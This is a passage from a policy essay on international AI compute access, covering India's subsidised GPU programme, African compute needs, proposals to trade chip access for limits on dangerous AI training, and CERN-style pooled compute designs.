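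Two people interviewed for Akshita Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026) disagree about who should get scarce chips. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, fears that first-come, first-served allocation favours institutions that are good at writing proposals. He would guarantee a basic allotment to researchers working on safety and on India's many languages. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would concentrate subsidised chips on a few strong players, because scale matters so much for frontier models. This is a political choice about a public resource, and an international promise of GPU-hours would leave it to whichever officials were in charge.

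### How much of India's subsidised compute people use

India has run one of the developing world's largest trials of public compute. Its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a briefing from PIB, the government's press office.

Cloud companies bid to supply most of the chips, instead of the government buying them itself. The lowest bid for each kind of chip sets its price, and the government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. According to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, users register, prove that they are eligible and submit a short project proposal. Senior researchers who want no subsidy can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours automatically if chips are available. A committee reviews larger requests and every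 request for a subsidy, judging each project's clarity, national importance, social benefit and team.

The programme originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs and had 38,231 by March 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 approved projects, more than any other group.

Use grew much more slowly. That same month, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that only a fifth of the GPUs were in use. According to the website veda.ng, which cites an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the programme had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. The Centre for Society and Policy found a higher number on the official portal, 22,754 allocated by November 2025,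 so the sources evidently define allocation differently. None of them suggests that the pool was close to full use.

One official figure makes the programme look even less used than it is. A minister told parliament in August 2026 that 237 projects had approval for 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could supply that in ten days. The total almost certainly leaves out the companies building large models. One of them, Sarvam, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which alone is about 18 million GPU-hours.

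Telecomlive attributes the large number of idle chips to slow deployment and allocation, and to the finances of the companies meant to use them, which still have to pay at least 60% of the bill. The people Singh interviewed also cited a seven-day limit on leases, which makes it risky to start a long job, and sudden rises in the cost of compute, which a startup that has promised its customers a fixed price cannot easily absorb. Subbarao pointed to breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer, and to chips better suited to running models than to training large ones. Most of these problems concern how the programme works, and they would discourage even people who badly wanted compute.

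Demand also seems to be rising. The Centre for Society and Policy found about 4.4 billion rupees of subsidies on the portal in November 2025, and IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gives an undated total of 13.3 billion. If that total is later, as seems likely, subsidies have tripled, though they measure money allotted, not chips in use. But the growth was not enough to fill the pool. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

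Idle chips are common in the private sector as well. TechRadar's *5% utilization is a math fail* reports that GPUs averaged 5% utilisation in a sample of commercial cloud systems studied by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Indian one, because it measures how much of each rented chip's capacity is used, while the Indian figure measures how many chips have a user at all. But Cast AI's finding makes idle capacity weaker evidence that governments in particular waste chips.

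India's arrangement had one real advantage in that private companies bore most of the cost of idle chips. By February 2026 IndiaAI had received only 3.9% of its five-year budget, according to veda.ng. A country that accepted a donated data centre would lack this protection and have to pay for staff, cooling and repairs whether or not anyone used the machines. India is now giving up some of that protection. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of chip time in advance and hand it out as people apply. That should reassure suppliers, but taxpayers will bear the cost of any time that goes unused.

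The government is also likely to encourage suppliers to sell abroad, so India's surplus could help other countries. But foreign buyers would pay commercial rates, because officials do not want the subsidised prices to apply outside India.

### Electricity, skills and demand

Many people working on AI access in poorer countries doubt that chips are the main shortage. Gitau, who once worked on digital projects for the African Development Bank, told the New Delhi session recorded by Digital Watch that officials would buy computers and find three years later that nobody had ever switched them on. She expects the same to happen to GPUs in countries without the power, people or data to use them. Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI, warned at the same session of data centres becoming "white elephants".

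Gitau's company rates countries separately on demand for compute and readiness to run it. Nigeria comes first on demand, with about 110 million internet users and strong online commerce and finance, but it has problems with readiness, including power supply. Gitau advises governments to train people, prepare datasets and find good uses before spending money on a computing facility.

The Science for Africa Foundation (2026) also concludes, from a survey of African institutions, that the constraint is "not hardware scarcity alone". It lists weaknesses in storage, software, connectivity, energy, procurement, funding and skills. GPUs are also on the list, so the survey does not show that Africa has enough of them. The foundation received 118 responses from 28 countries, kept 67 after checking their quality, and scored the continent's readiness for scientific computing at 1.2 out of 3. That score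 is only a rough guide because it is based on 67 institutions.

Electricity is the most obvious obstacle. Roughly 600 million Africans, 43% of the population, had no electricity in 2022, according to Effoduh and colleagues. Dhar asked in New Delhi whether countries in that position should put compute first. The answer depends heavily on how much compute is involved. Supplying Gitau's 2.5 million GPU-hours would take about 285 chips, which would draw about 0.4 megawatts in total, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Africa already has 500 to 600 megawatts of working data centre capacity, according to THISDAY's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026). Research computing on this scale would therefore take very little power away from households, although it would need a site with a reliable supply.

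The trade-off starts to matter with larger plans. In the same talk, Gitau said that Burundi might need 50 megawatts of GPUs. That much power would run about 36,000 chips, which would produce over a hundred times the GPU-hours that she says the whole continent needs. She may have meant the 50-megawatt figure only as an illustration, but anyone using her estimates in a negotiation should say which one they are using.

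Garg, who chairs the New Delhi working group on AI resources, also puts other needs ahead of hardware. When a moderator asked for the biggest barrier to democratising AI compute, Garg named open models and the skills to use them, and said that infrastructure "might get acquired over time". Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that nobody can keep a data centre business going in Africa without clear uses for it. The moderator, Faith Waidaka, who builds data centres in Africa, then asked the panel how they would spend $500 million, and nobody's first choice was chips. Kim chose practical applications, Garg chose skills and small specialised models, and Sanjay Jain of the Gates Foundation chose digital health records and identity systems. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, wanted to spread the money across open models, training and local users.

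Supporters of universal access can accept nearly all of this objection. The South Centre told the Geneva dialogue that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". The objection is strong against donating data centres alone, but much weaker against a package that includes training and support.

It also tends to treat skills and compute as separate shortages, when each partly causes the other. Effoduh and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. People without chips to practise on learn more slowly or leave, so a government that waits for skilled people before providing any compute may wait a long time. It would probably do better to start with a small amount of rented compute and add more as people use it up.

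### What cheap and open models change

Poorer countries may need much less compute if they can use models that others have already trained. Effoduh and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported training a leading model in late 2024 for about $6 million, compared with about $80 million for Meta's Llama 3. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it, but a country that downloads the model does not have to repeat the training run or the experiments.

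Many Indian startups already work this way, according to Singh. Kanishk Agrawal of the IT company Judge Group India said that his firm mostly adapts and runs existing models, and that building a large one from scratch takes more compute and data than many startups can manage. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, estimated that more than 60% of startups asking for GPUs want them for running models, while training still uses about 80% of GPU hours. Even Sarvam, which has trained its own models on subsidised chips, announced in November 2026 that it would offer a service for running open-weight models, including several from China. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think it is fair to ask whether public money should support such a service, but they blame a government policy that backs a few companies without building an industry around them.

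Open models therefore reduce the need for training compute but increase demand for compute to run them, and they also require expertise. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what an AI system would need to qualify as a digital public good, a certified status for open software and data that serve development. No AI system had yet obtained it. In a foreword, the head of the United Nations University explains that "open" describes a system's licence while "public good" describes who benefits, and that people without data, compute and expertise may be unable to use a model even if its licence is open.

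Nishant Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that governments should subsidise data rather than compute. He says the price of a given level of AI capability keeps falling without public help, whereas nobody will collect good data in India's smaller languages unless someone pays for it. Compute takes over 40% of the mission's budget. Subbarao likewise told Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus".

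I find only half of this persuasive.

The case for paying for data is strong, but falling prices do not help a researcher who needs compute this year, and demand for chips still exceeds supply. Prices also fall only for existing capabilities, while a country trying to match the newest models faces rising costs.

### What basic access would cost

Gitau's estimate and India's prices let us calculate the cost of a basic level of access. At India's average subsidised rate of 65 rupees an hour, 2.5 million GPU-hours would cost 162.5 million rupees, or about $1.9 million at 87 rupees to the dollar. That rate covers many kinds of chip, and is available to users only because the Indian government pays up to 40% of the bill. The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* gives the subsidised price of an H100, the chip many developers use for training, as 92 rupees an hour. The table shows how the total changes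 with the price.

| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Cost of 2.5 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| India's average subsidised rate | ₹65 | $1.9 million |
| Subsidised H100 in India | ₹92 | $2.6 million |
| India's average winning bid, before subsidy | about ₹115 | $3.3 million |
| H100 winning bid, before subsidy | about ₹140 | $4.0 million |
| Older A100 chip from an international cloud company | $3.67 to $4.10 | $9.2 million to $10.3 million |

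An African buyer would probably pay a price between those in the last two rows, since the subsidy is for Indian users and suppliers will charge foreigners more than their winning bids. Staff, storage and connectivity would add to the bill, but the total is still small for a continent.

The demand figure is less certain than the prices. The World Economic Forum reports 7 million GPU-hours of unmet African demand for training over three years, but that number probably comes from the same estimate as Gitau's rather than supporting it independently. Gitau's three-year total is 7.5 million hours, of which she says Africa has 5%, leaving about 7.1 million unmet.

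Her figure for supply is also hard to reconcile with the number of chips already on the continent. The African company Cassava has received about 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, according to CIO Africa's *Inside Africa's push to bring the AI era home*. Running all year, they could provide about 26 million GPU-hours, ten times what Gitau says Africa needs. If both figures are right, many African researchers lack compute because they cannot afford or access it, and money for GPU-hours would help them sooner than another data centre.

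Frontier development costs far more. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. The cost of a $300 million to $400 million run would cover Africa's 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for 160 to 210 years at India's subsidised rate, or for roughly 30 to 40 years at international cloud prices.

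The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went on the final runs for released models. Salaries are an additional cost. In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

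Basic access and frontier development are therefore different demands. While most of the programme's chips were idle, the member of parliament Raghav Chadha warned that a pool of about 34,000 GPUs was too small to train advanced models, as Free Press Journal's *GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion* reports. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the technology ministry, told a conference that the country might need 200,000, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*. India can have more chips than its startups and universities currently use, but still be unable to compete at the frontier because it has too few and they are spread across too many suppliers.

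The UN's proposed $3 billion fund would face the same choice. It is less than OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so it could not fund even one frontier developer for a year. If spent on basic access, it could buy Gitau's 2.5 million GPU-hours every year for about three centuries, even at international cloud prices. A few years' supply would leave plenty of money for the electricity, training and data that many countries need first, according to her readiness index.

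## The proposal to trade access for limits on dangerous AI

Basic research compute for Africa would cost a few million dollars a year, so the countries that control the chip supply could provide it cheaply. Several proposals would have them ask for safety commitments in return. Under conditional access, a state gets chips, compute or models only if it accepts limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI and lets others check that it complies. This gives suppliers a selfish reason to share, which arguments from need and human rights do not.

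### How the bargain works

The designs differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The countries that make advanced chips agree on rules for the riskiest AI work, and on a body to check compliance.
2. A country that wants chips writes those rules into its own law and accepts some form of inspection.
3. Once the country passes, the chip-making countries let their companies sell to it. In some versions they also give it compute, models or money.
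4. Countries that refuse, or that break the rules later, get no more chips.

The limits usually apply to training. Most designs measure a training run by the number of calculations it takes, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out the version closest to these four steps. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, calls it the Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) offers recipients more. Cullen O'Keefe, formerly of OpenAI, takes the title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology.

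The harshest design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The United States nearly put into effect a version of the bargain in which it alone set the terms. Its AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The rule placed almost no restrictions on close allies, barred sales of American chips to countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, and set limits and security conditions for a large middle group. The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025, so it is not known how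 the middle group would have responded.

### What members would get and give up

The Secure Chips Agreement mainly offers members permission to buy and import large numbers of advanced chips, which non-members could not do. An international AI agency would also promote access, for example by helping countries build skills and computing infrastructure, but Belfield does not say how much help it would give or who would pay.

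In return, a member would regulate the largest training runs, those above about 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to tell the government before starting one, protect the model from theft, report on how they use their data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might eventually be able to refuse a run. The controls would affect fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips.

Most poor countries would give up little under this deal, but they would also gain little, because permission to buy chips is of little use to a country that cannot afford them. Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's present need is equivalent to about 285 chips running all year. If these were H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, they would need about 28 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit would therefore not restrict their users for now, though the government would still have to set up a regulator.

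Chips for Peace would require the countries that stand to gain most from AI to contribute to programmes for those that would otherwise gain little. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to offer. Members would apply common safety standards to frontier systems, but the agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities.

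MIRI's draft sets much stricter limits and offers less in return. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report the run in advance, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. These limits are meant to prevent superintelligence, but they would also affect an ordinary university computing centre. A training run on Gitau's 285 chips would reach the reporting threshold in about a day and the ban in three and a half months. The chips would also have to be kept at a declared, monitored site, because the draft requires this of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

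Members would keep the right to own and operate supervised chips, and sales between members would have a presumption of approval. The draft doesn't guarantee anyone a supply of chips, though members could make voluntary contributions towards beneficial uses of safe AI. These are poor terms for countries seeking help with development. But the draft's supporters think the alternative is human extinction, so they see the main benefit to each member as the other members accepting limits too.

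These drafts developed from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), which offered even less on access. Its only sentence on the subject would have states collaborate "in good-faith" on distributing the benefits of safe AI. It set the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and applied it to possessing and using systems as well as developing them. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to the AI applications people already use.

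### Who decides, and what happens to countries that stay out

The Secure Chips Agreement would need very few governments to start, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The international agency would develop the standards and monitor compliance, and the chip-making states would refuse large chip sales to any country that failed to meet them. A country that later complied could rejoin. Belfield expects the agency would more likely begin with American allies than with China. He argues that members would have good reason to refuse chips to "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money.

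O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Under his proposal, governments would negotiate common standards and each apply them at home. To enforce these standards, a central organisation would send inspectors, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence services and diplomacy. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

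Under MIRI's draft treaty, a council of 15 would run the system. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. A simple majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips. If there were credible evidence that one was pursuing superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

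*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, makes a newer and much gentler proposal. It would limit binding rules to loss of control over frontier AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would cover only systems above a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed exceptional capabilities. Governments would negotiate these rules and the access commitments as a single deal in the UN's Global Dialogue.

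| Design | What members get | What it restricts | Who decides | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to buy advanced chips in bulk | Training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, which need oversight | Chip-making states, relying on an international agency | No bulk sales until they comply |
| Chips for Peace | A choice of models, computing capacity, training or cash | Frontier systems that fail common safety standards | Members jointly set standards and apply them at home | No frontier hardware or software |
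| The superintelligence treaty | The right to own and buy supervised chips | All training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and much AI research | A 15-member council with no vetoes | No chips, and possibly force if they pursue superintelligence |
| The ICT4Peace proposal | Funded help with open models and regional compute | Extreme risks from systems above 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Governments in the UN Dialogue, with its scientific panel reviewing the threshold | No specified penalty |

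The ICT4Peace design has a free-rider problem. Much of the access it offers comes through open models, which a country can download without signing anything. It could reserve only the money and the pooled compute for members, so those would have to be generous enough to persuade countries to join.

### What suppliers could share, and why they would

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most thorough analysis of the supply side. It sorts what suppliers could share into three groups: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

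Money is the most flexible benefit to offer, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. But governments have a poor record of making large transfers. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

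Access to models is cheaper to provide, but it can still be expensive for users. At early 2025 prices, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Suppliers could charge less in poorer countries, as many software companies do, but some customers elsewhere would disguise their location to get the lower price.

Compute is useful for almost any AI project. For a supplier, cloud compute suits a conditional deal better than shipped chips because it is easier to withdraw.

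Dennis and colleagues also find several reasons why governments might want to share. Some want to speed up development in poorer countries or make them less dependent on foreign technology. Others act in their own interest, to win allies and markets or to persuade more countries to adopt safety standards. Safety rules burden the countries that adopt them but benefit everyone, so each government is tempted to leave the effort to others. Offering access can compensate the countries that take part.

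Sharing can also directly make each side safer. The United States gives China data on objects in orbit because a satellite collision would harm both countries. AI that detects new diseases or defends computer networks might be worth sharing for the same reason.

American policy currently favours sharing for commercial and strategic reasons. According to the Atlantic Council, the US AI export programme offers financing and technical volunteers, and aims to pair partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. None of these measures requires the buyer to limit dangerous AI. The US government could add such a condition to the financing, but this would make its offer less attractive.

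Researchers at Oxford have looked for ways to combine wide access to AI with non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) presents ideas from a workshop held that September. For example, India's public supercomputers could provide compute credits and host multilingual models for partner countries. As part of what the initiative calls "responsible openness", developers could publish models under licences with safeguards, and patent holders could pool their rights, as some drug companies have done for life-saving medicines.

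These ideas suit models that are not especially dangerous. A licence can forbid people to use a model to build a weapon, but it can't stop them, and nobody can recall a published model. The initiative also proposes that developing countries lead a review of the harms and benefits AI has already brought them. This review could improve any version of the bargain, since most work on AI risk barely covers harms such as exploitative data labelling.

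### When a state would join

A state will join if the value of the access, minus what it loses by accepting the limits, is more than it could get outside the agreement. The following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose access is worth 5 to a country and the limits impose a loss of 3, so joining is worth 2. If staying out is worth only 1, the country joins. Now suppose a rival supplier offers chips and models without the limits, which raises the value of staying out to 4. The country refuses the deal, even though its terms have not changed. To persuade the country to join, the first supplier would have to raise the value of access above 7 or reduce the loss from the limits below 1.

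Both suppliers could avoid this problem by attaching the same limits to what they sell. They could then compete on price and quality without offering buyers a way around the limits. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that American and Soviet companies competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements.

The value of joining also depends on how reliable the access is, because a country accepts the limits right away but receives the access over many years, and the supplier might withdraw it. If the country could lose the access entirely while still bearing the limits, the access has to be more than 80% likely to last for joining to be worth more than 1. It is reasonable to fear such a loss. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for every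 customer in the world, only days after launching them.

Some buyers want to avoid conditions altogether. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* advises Australia to seek "unconditional capability parity" with what Americans can use at home. It recommends bargaining with Australia's critical minerals, computing infrastructure and ability to test AI systems, though few poor countries have as much to offer.

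A country with no frontier developers gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but its signature also does little for safety. The countries whose restraint matters most have the money and ambition to build frontier systems, so they would give up more by accepting the limit. They can also get chips elsewhere more easily, so the deal offers them less. A conditional deal might therefore attract many members but not these countries.

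This calculation leaves out the safety a country gains from other countries' limits, because the country gets most of that safety whether or not it joins. Nearly all these designs therefore deny something valuable to countries that stay out.

### Whether sharing would spread the danger

Some people who take AI risks seriously oppose the bargain because they don't want the suppliers to share at all. In a December 2024 survey of American debates, the Carnegie Endowment describes a "strategy of control" popular with national security officials. Its supporters think the risks of letting powerful AI spread beyond a few close allies outweigh the benefits of exporting more of it.

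Sharing AI resources carries risks. A recipient could use shared compute to train a dangerous model, or a criminal group could steal one from a poorly protected data centre. O'Keefe worries about a country that joins, collects chips and model weights, and then leaves with them. Sharing could also encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that if sharing technology narrows the gap between the leader and a follower, the follower may decide it has a chance of winning.

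A supplier can avoid much of this risk by choosing carefully what to share. Cash does not directly give anyone a dangerous model, and a promise of future income may make losing the race less frightening. A supplier can also keep a model on its own machines and let others use it remotely, while restricting how they can modify it. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with internet infrastructure and narrow applications in health or farming, which carry so little risk that they hardly need safety conditions.

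I think revocable access is a good answer on safety, but the more easily a supplier can take something back, the less the recipient can rely on it. A country that wants its own chips because it fears dependence will not see a revocable cloud account as much of a substitute. The bargain has to offer something useful enough to attract members but not dangerous if a member keeps it after leaving. Training, a better electricity supply and cash meet that test, but chips and model weights often don't.

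### Whether the conditions would entrench the leaders

Belfield accepts that critics might see the Secure Chips Agreement as an unfair division between countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and countries that are not. Large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to earn access to something they can already pay for. Stauffacher says more bluntly that most nations will reject a deal that looks like the leaders "pulling up the ladder behind them".

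A conditional offer can leave a country worse off than before. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state might restrict a technology that was spreading through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Suppose a country gets benefits worth 3 from the open market. The suppliers impose controls that cut this to 1, then offer membership worth 2. The country joins, and the suppliers can call this voluntary, but it has lost 1 compared with where it began.

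One reply from supporters of conditional access is that the leading countries would be bound as well. Belfield's design requires every member state to regulate its frontier developers, and nearly all of these developers are in the United States and China. If China stayed out, the limits would therefore fall mainly on American companies. Belfield also notes that his agreement would at least offer China a way to buy advanced chips, which the export controls he was writing about did not.

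However, the same rule can affect countries differently. MIRI's draft treaty bans new training runs above its threshold for everyone, but companies would keep the models they had already trained, and other countries would have no right to use those models without the owner's permission. A country without a frontier model when the treaty took effect could not legally train one afterwards. This may be worth accepting to prevent extinction, but the countries that already have frontier models would keep their lead.

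The other main reply is to give recipients more control over the terms. O'Keefe would bring them into the negotiations from the start, and Stauffacher insists that access be "real, funded, and early". It would help a great deal if suppliers delivered a year or two of compute before inspections began, because recipients would not have to rely entirely on a promise. This would shift more of the risk to suppliers, who can bear it more easily.

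### Whether suppliers can keep their hold

All the designs that deny outsiders chips assume that chips will stay scarce and that dangerous AI will need a lot of them. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms became far more efficient or developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites.

Efficiency is a problem for the limits as well as for the suppliers' leverage. Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) faces the same problem, although it proposes blocking large training runs by restricting compute and does not offer access in exchange for restraint. It suggests lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with fewer calculations.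 Miotti likewise expected his thresholds to fall.

Lowering the threshold works for a while, but each cut brings in more ordinary users. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within ten years to keep catching it. The 285 chips that would now need 28 years to reach the limit could reach the new one in about ten days. A deal that barely restricts poor countries at first would become much more intrusive, and they might reasonably ask about this before signing.

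MIRI's draft tries to prevent the problem by restricting research that makes AI more efficient to develop or use. But efficiency also makes AI affordable in countries with few chips, so the restrictions would take away one of their best routes to access.

Belfield's partial answer is that chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations arrive so quickly that a country cut off from them soon falls behind the frontier. This is persuasive if the aim is to stop outsiders competing with the leaders, but weaker if the aim is to stop them reaching a particular dangerous capability, because old chips and better algorithms may eventually be enough to reach it.

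Smuggling also weakens the suppliers' control. In Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which is hard to reconcile with Belfield's earlier statement, in 2024, that most assessments found smuggling small and insignificant. The registry Belfield proposes might reduce smuggling, though it would start with reports from only six companies. Random audits would make it harder for a seller to deny responsibility.

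The time to offer such a deal may also be short. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that some of the chip features such agreements need would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if work started now, that would not happen until the early 2030s, and by then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated. O'Keefe expects that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined. The suppliers therefore have most to gain from offering a deal now, while they control something other countries cannot easily get elsewhere.

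## Proposals to own or buy computing power jointly

Under conditional access, suppliers keep the hardware. Other proposals would have countries own or buy compute together, so that a small state would have a vote or a share in a large contract instead of being a minor customer. Members would still depend on the same few companies for chips, most of them American, and export controls would apply to a joint data centre as they do to a national one. But pooling could change the price, the terms, and who decides how to use the machines.

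### How CERN shares costs and votes

CERN is the most often cited model. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires each member to pay according to its national income. The Council, where every member sits, can cap any country's share and charge poorer members less. A state that joins late pays extra towards equipment the others have already bought. A state that falls more than two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote.

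CERN says its 25 members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026. Germany pays 20.4% of that and Estonia 0.17%, but each has one vote, and two-thirds of the members voting can adopt a budget. The 17 smallest contributors could therefore outvote the eight largest, which pay 77% of the money.

Large states probably accept one vote per country at CERN because its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so a big contributor that loses a vote doesn't give its rivals an advantage. A frontier model has commercial and military value, which makes one vote per country much harder for the largest contributors to accept.

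CERN's members also get some of their money back through contracts. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* compares each country's share of supply contracts with its share of the budget, and classes a country as "poorly balanced" if its contract share is smaller. An AI facility would struggle to copy this because CERN credits supplies to the country that manufactures them, and the facility would spend much of its budget on chips from Taiwan.

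Scientific committees choose which proposed experiments get time on CERN's accelerators, and a country does not get more time by paying more. The teams that run the experiments come from many countries.

### Designs for a CERN for AI

UNCTAD's proposed facility would be global and aim for equitable access. The more detailed designs are European and more selective. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its proposed institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The total is eight or nine times what CERN's members pay over the same period. The EU, member governments and private partners would provide most of the money.

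A board of national representatives would set strategy and approve major decisions, with votes partly weighted by investment. The founders would be EU and neighbouring states plus trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members, paying less and taking part only in less sensitive work, such as using products over the cloud. The institution would allocate machine time mainly to research programmes it selected and rent out spare capacity. A member would therefore be paying mostly for influence over the research and access to the results, whereas African researchers are asking for GPU-hours.

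*Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, also by the Centre for Future Generations, calls for Europe to have about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five linked campuses. Each superchip contains two processors and has about the computing power of five H100s, so the total would equal about a million H100s, or 6% of the world's AI compute.

Supporters disagree about how many sites there should be. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single centre. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* attributes CERN's success partly to having its people and equipment in one place and partly to long-term funding secured by treaty. But a European Commission source told Science|Business that EU states would struggle to agree on one location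 because AI is so sensitive.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI researchers and some compute but too little to reach the frontier alone. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff to a few core sites, and their access to the results could depend on how much they gave.

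The blueprint has a clear economic argument for pooling. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can split the cost and each get the whole model. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so sharing saves much less. The argument is strongest for countries that want to build frontier models. A poor country that mainly wants to run and adapt open models would gain less from joint ownership, though it might still get a better price by buying with others.

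Two related designs would make companies partners. Belfield suggests a US-led alliance that would pool public and private money for frontier infrastructure, and notes that some corporate megaprojects, such as gas terminals, have cost $20 billion to $50 billion. Public AI (2025) supports an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory owned jointly by governments and companies.

### The G7 cluster and the Intelsat model

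In February 2026, *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues from ten institutions, proposed that the G7 countries take a smaller first step by setting up a shared cluster for public-interest AI research. If this built enough trust, the countries could later fund and govern frontier models jointly. The paper does not specify the cluster's size, budget or host, or how its computing time would be divided. It also calls on the G7 to treat developing countries as active partners in AI, but does not reserve any of the cluster for them.

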